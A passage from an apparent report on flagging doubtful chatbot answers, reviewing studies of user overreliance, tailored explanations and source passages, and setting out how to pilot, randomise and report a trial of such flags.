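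These patterns are signs of deference, and they may help the company estimate how many people a flag could affect. They don't show that people lacked knowledge, because an electrician who pastes a cable size without editing it may have recognised it as correct. The participants also worked under time pressure and had been told to use the chatbot, which probably encouraged copying.

### Objections to guessing about users

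The company will sometimes misjudge which users are strong. In the earlier example, flagging for everyone raised average accuracy by two points, because strong users gained eight and weak users lost four. If the company flags only for people it judges to be strong, and it is right 80% of the time, the average rises by 2.8 points. If it is right 67% of the time, the gain is the same as from flagging for everyone. Below that the gain is smaller, falling to one point at 50%.

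Much less depends on knowing who is weak if the flag comes with a good fallback.

Inferring what people know from their behaviour raises a stronger privacy objection than asking them. A log of keystrokes and pauses can reveal far more than what someone knows about tenancy law, and an employer might like to see it. The company could keep its estimates on the user's device, separate them by subject and delete them after the session. Srinivasan and Thomason argue that developers should tell people when an assistant is modelling their trust, and warn that others could use such a model to manipulate them. Disclosure doesn't remove that danger, because a company could still use the model to target sales at people who are easily persuaded.

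People may also resent an assistant that treats them as ignorant. The message can avoid this by describing the answer instead of the person, as in "This deadline depends on the type of tenancy." Letting users choose how much help they see would avoid it too, but their choices would depend on how confident they feel, so the apprentice with the wrong rule of thumb would probably turn the help off.

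### Matching the message to the user

A user who knows the subject well may only need the assistant to mark the doubtful point. If the assistant writes that its figure assumes the cable isn't buried, an electrician can correct it in seconds. The same note is no use to someone who doesn't know why burying a cable matters. They need a source, a check they can carry out, or a reason to wait, such as the risk of fire.

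The same applies when the assistant declines to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that some models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of its questions. It recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells people how to find reliable information themselves.

No study has directly compared these messages for strong and weak users, but Srinivasan and Thomason varied the help according to users' trust in the AI. When people rated their trust below 5 out of 10, they saw reasons for the AI's answer. When they rated it above 8, they saw reasons the answer might be wrong. In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, and half of them received this adjustment. When trust was low, the group with the adjustment rejected 44% of the model's correct advice, compared with 65% for the group without it. When trust was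 high, the group with the adjustment accepted 42% of the model's wrong advice, compared with 56% for the other group.

The counter-arguments were easy to produce. The model answered each question ten times, gave the most common answer as its advice, and used the reasoning behind a different answer as the reason for doubt. The same ten replies supplied a confidence score. A ten-second pause before people could answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help, and it was also untrue.

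These results are promising, but participants learned the right answer after every problem, so their trust was better informed than a chatbot user's would be. The help they had already received also influenced which later moments counted as low or high trust, so the comparison is less reliable than random assignment would normally make it. High trust also isn't always a mistake, since a user who is weak at the task may be worse off after reading reasons to doubt an accurate assistant.

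The best kind of help also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested several kinds of help alongside an AI that was right 60% of the time. On visual pattern puzzles, people who saw only the AI's answer did about as well as people who also saw an explanation, a heat map or probabilities. On LSAT logic questions, people who saw an explanation from a language model were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. Each group had only 20 people, but the explanation's advantage was large.

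Explanations did much worse in a study by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in which 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 70% of the facts were right. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers caught in this table are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

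| Help | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 91% | 74% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33 | 84% | 81% | 83.1% |
| Explanation | 25 | 98% | 40% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but only because most of the facts were right. Flagged answers are wrong much more often. If the AI were right on 45% of them and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 81% with the whole article, 82% with the passages and 66% with the explanation. The company should therefore show passages from a source with flagged answers. It should also link to the full text, because on answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with the explanation.

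The explanations may have failed here because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The LSAT questions contained everything people needed to check the reasoning. The electrician can check an explanation of a cable calculation in a similar way, but when the model explains a deposit rule, she has to take the rule on trust.

### Piloting and randomising

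A pilot can show whether people notice the flag, what they think it means, how many answers it appears on and whether the link beside it works, but it has too few people to show whether the flag improves accuracy. Five hundred flagged answers would also be enough to estimate the AI's accuracy on them to within about four percentage points. If the AI is right on 70% of them and users' fallbacks are right 60% of the time, the company should lower the threshold before going further.

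The full trial should randomise users rather than answers. Someone who sees flags on some answers will read the unflagged ones differently, so one person can't serve as their own comparison. For users who see no flags, the system should still record which answers it would have flagged, so that the analysis can compare the same kinds of answer in both groups. A third group could see the flag without the source, to show how much of any benefit comes from the warning alone.

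The company also needs to know what people did in the end, and a chat log won't show what the electrician told her landlord. Recruiting people with their own questions, having them answer those questions at the end, and asking experts to mark the answers would be more reliable. Giving participants a set of test questions with known answers would make their levels of competence comparable.

### How flags fail

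Users may stop noticing flags that appear too often. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, reasons for doubt generally helped less when people saw them with every answer than when they saw them only at moments of high trust. If the same happens with flags, the company's data would show each flag having less effect on switching as people saw more of them. To test this, the company could flag a tenth of answers for one group and a third for another, then compare how often flags change decisions on the answers flagged in both groups. If they change fewer decisions in the second group, flagging a third of answers is too much.

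Users may also take an unflagged answer as verified. The earlier assistant is right on 75% of all its answers and on 45% of the fifth that it flags, so of every 1,000 answers, 110 are wrong and flagged, and 140 are wrong and unflagged. If flags lower the adoption of flagged mistakes by 25 percentage points, people adopt about 28 fewer of them. If the absence of a flag raises the adoption of unflagged mistakes by 20 points, people adopt 28 more of those, which cancels the benefit. A study that looked only at flagged answers would find the reduction but miss the increase. To detect the increase, the company has to compare users who see flags with users who don't on how often they switch to wrong answers that the system left unflagged.

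Flags can also make people reject correct answers, as the low-confidence labels did in the puzzle experiment. A sign of this is that people's switching to the AI's flagged answers falls at least as much when those answers are correct as when they are wrong. This harms weak users most, because they have more wrong answers for the AI to correct. If the confidence scores don't separate correct answers from wrong ones, moving the threshold may not help, and the company would do better to drop the flag and keep the source.

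### What to report

An average over all users could hide each of these failures, so the company should report the following separately for each level of competence:

- the share of answers flagged, and the AI's accuracy on flagged and unflagged answers;
- users' accuracy on the same questions without the AI;
- switch rates for right and wrong advice, on flagged and unflagged answers, with and without flags;
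- how many people used their own answer, checked or declined, and how often the first two led to a right answer;
- final accuracy, and the score after deducting the cost of mistakes;
- the time people spent, and how confident they were in answers that turned out to be wrong.

The company should assign people to these levels before the trial, using answers they gave without the assistant. It should also report a margin of error for each result.
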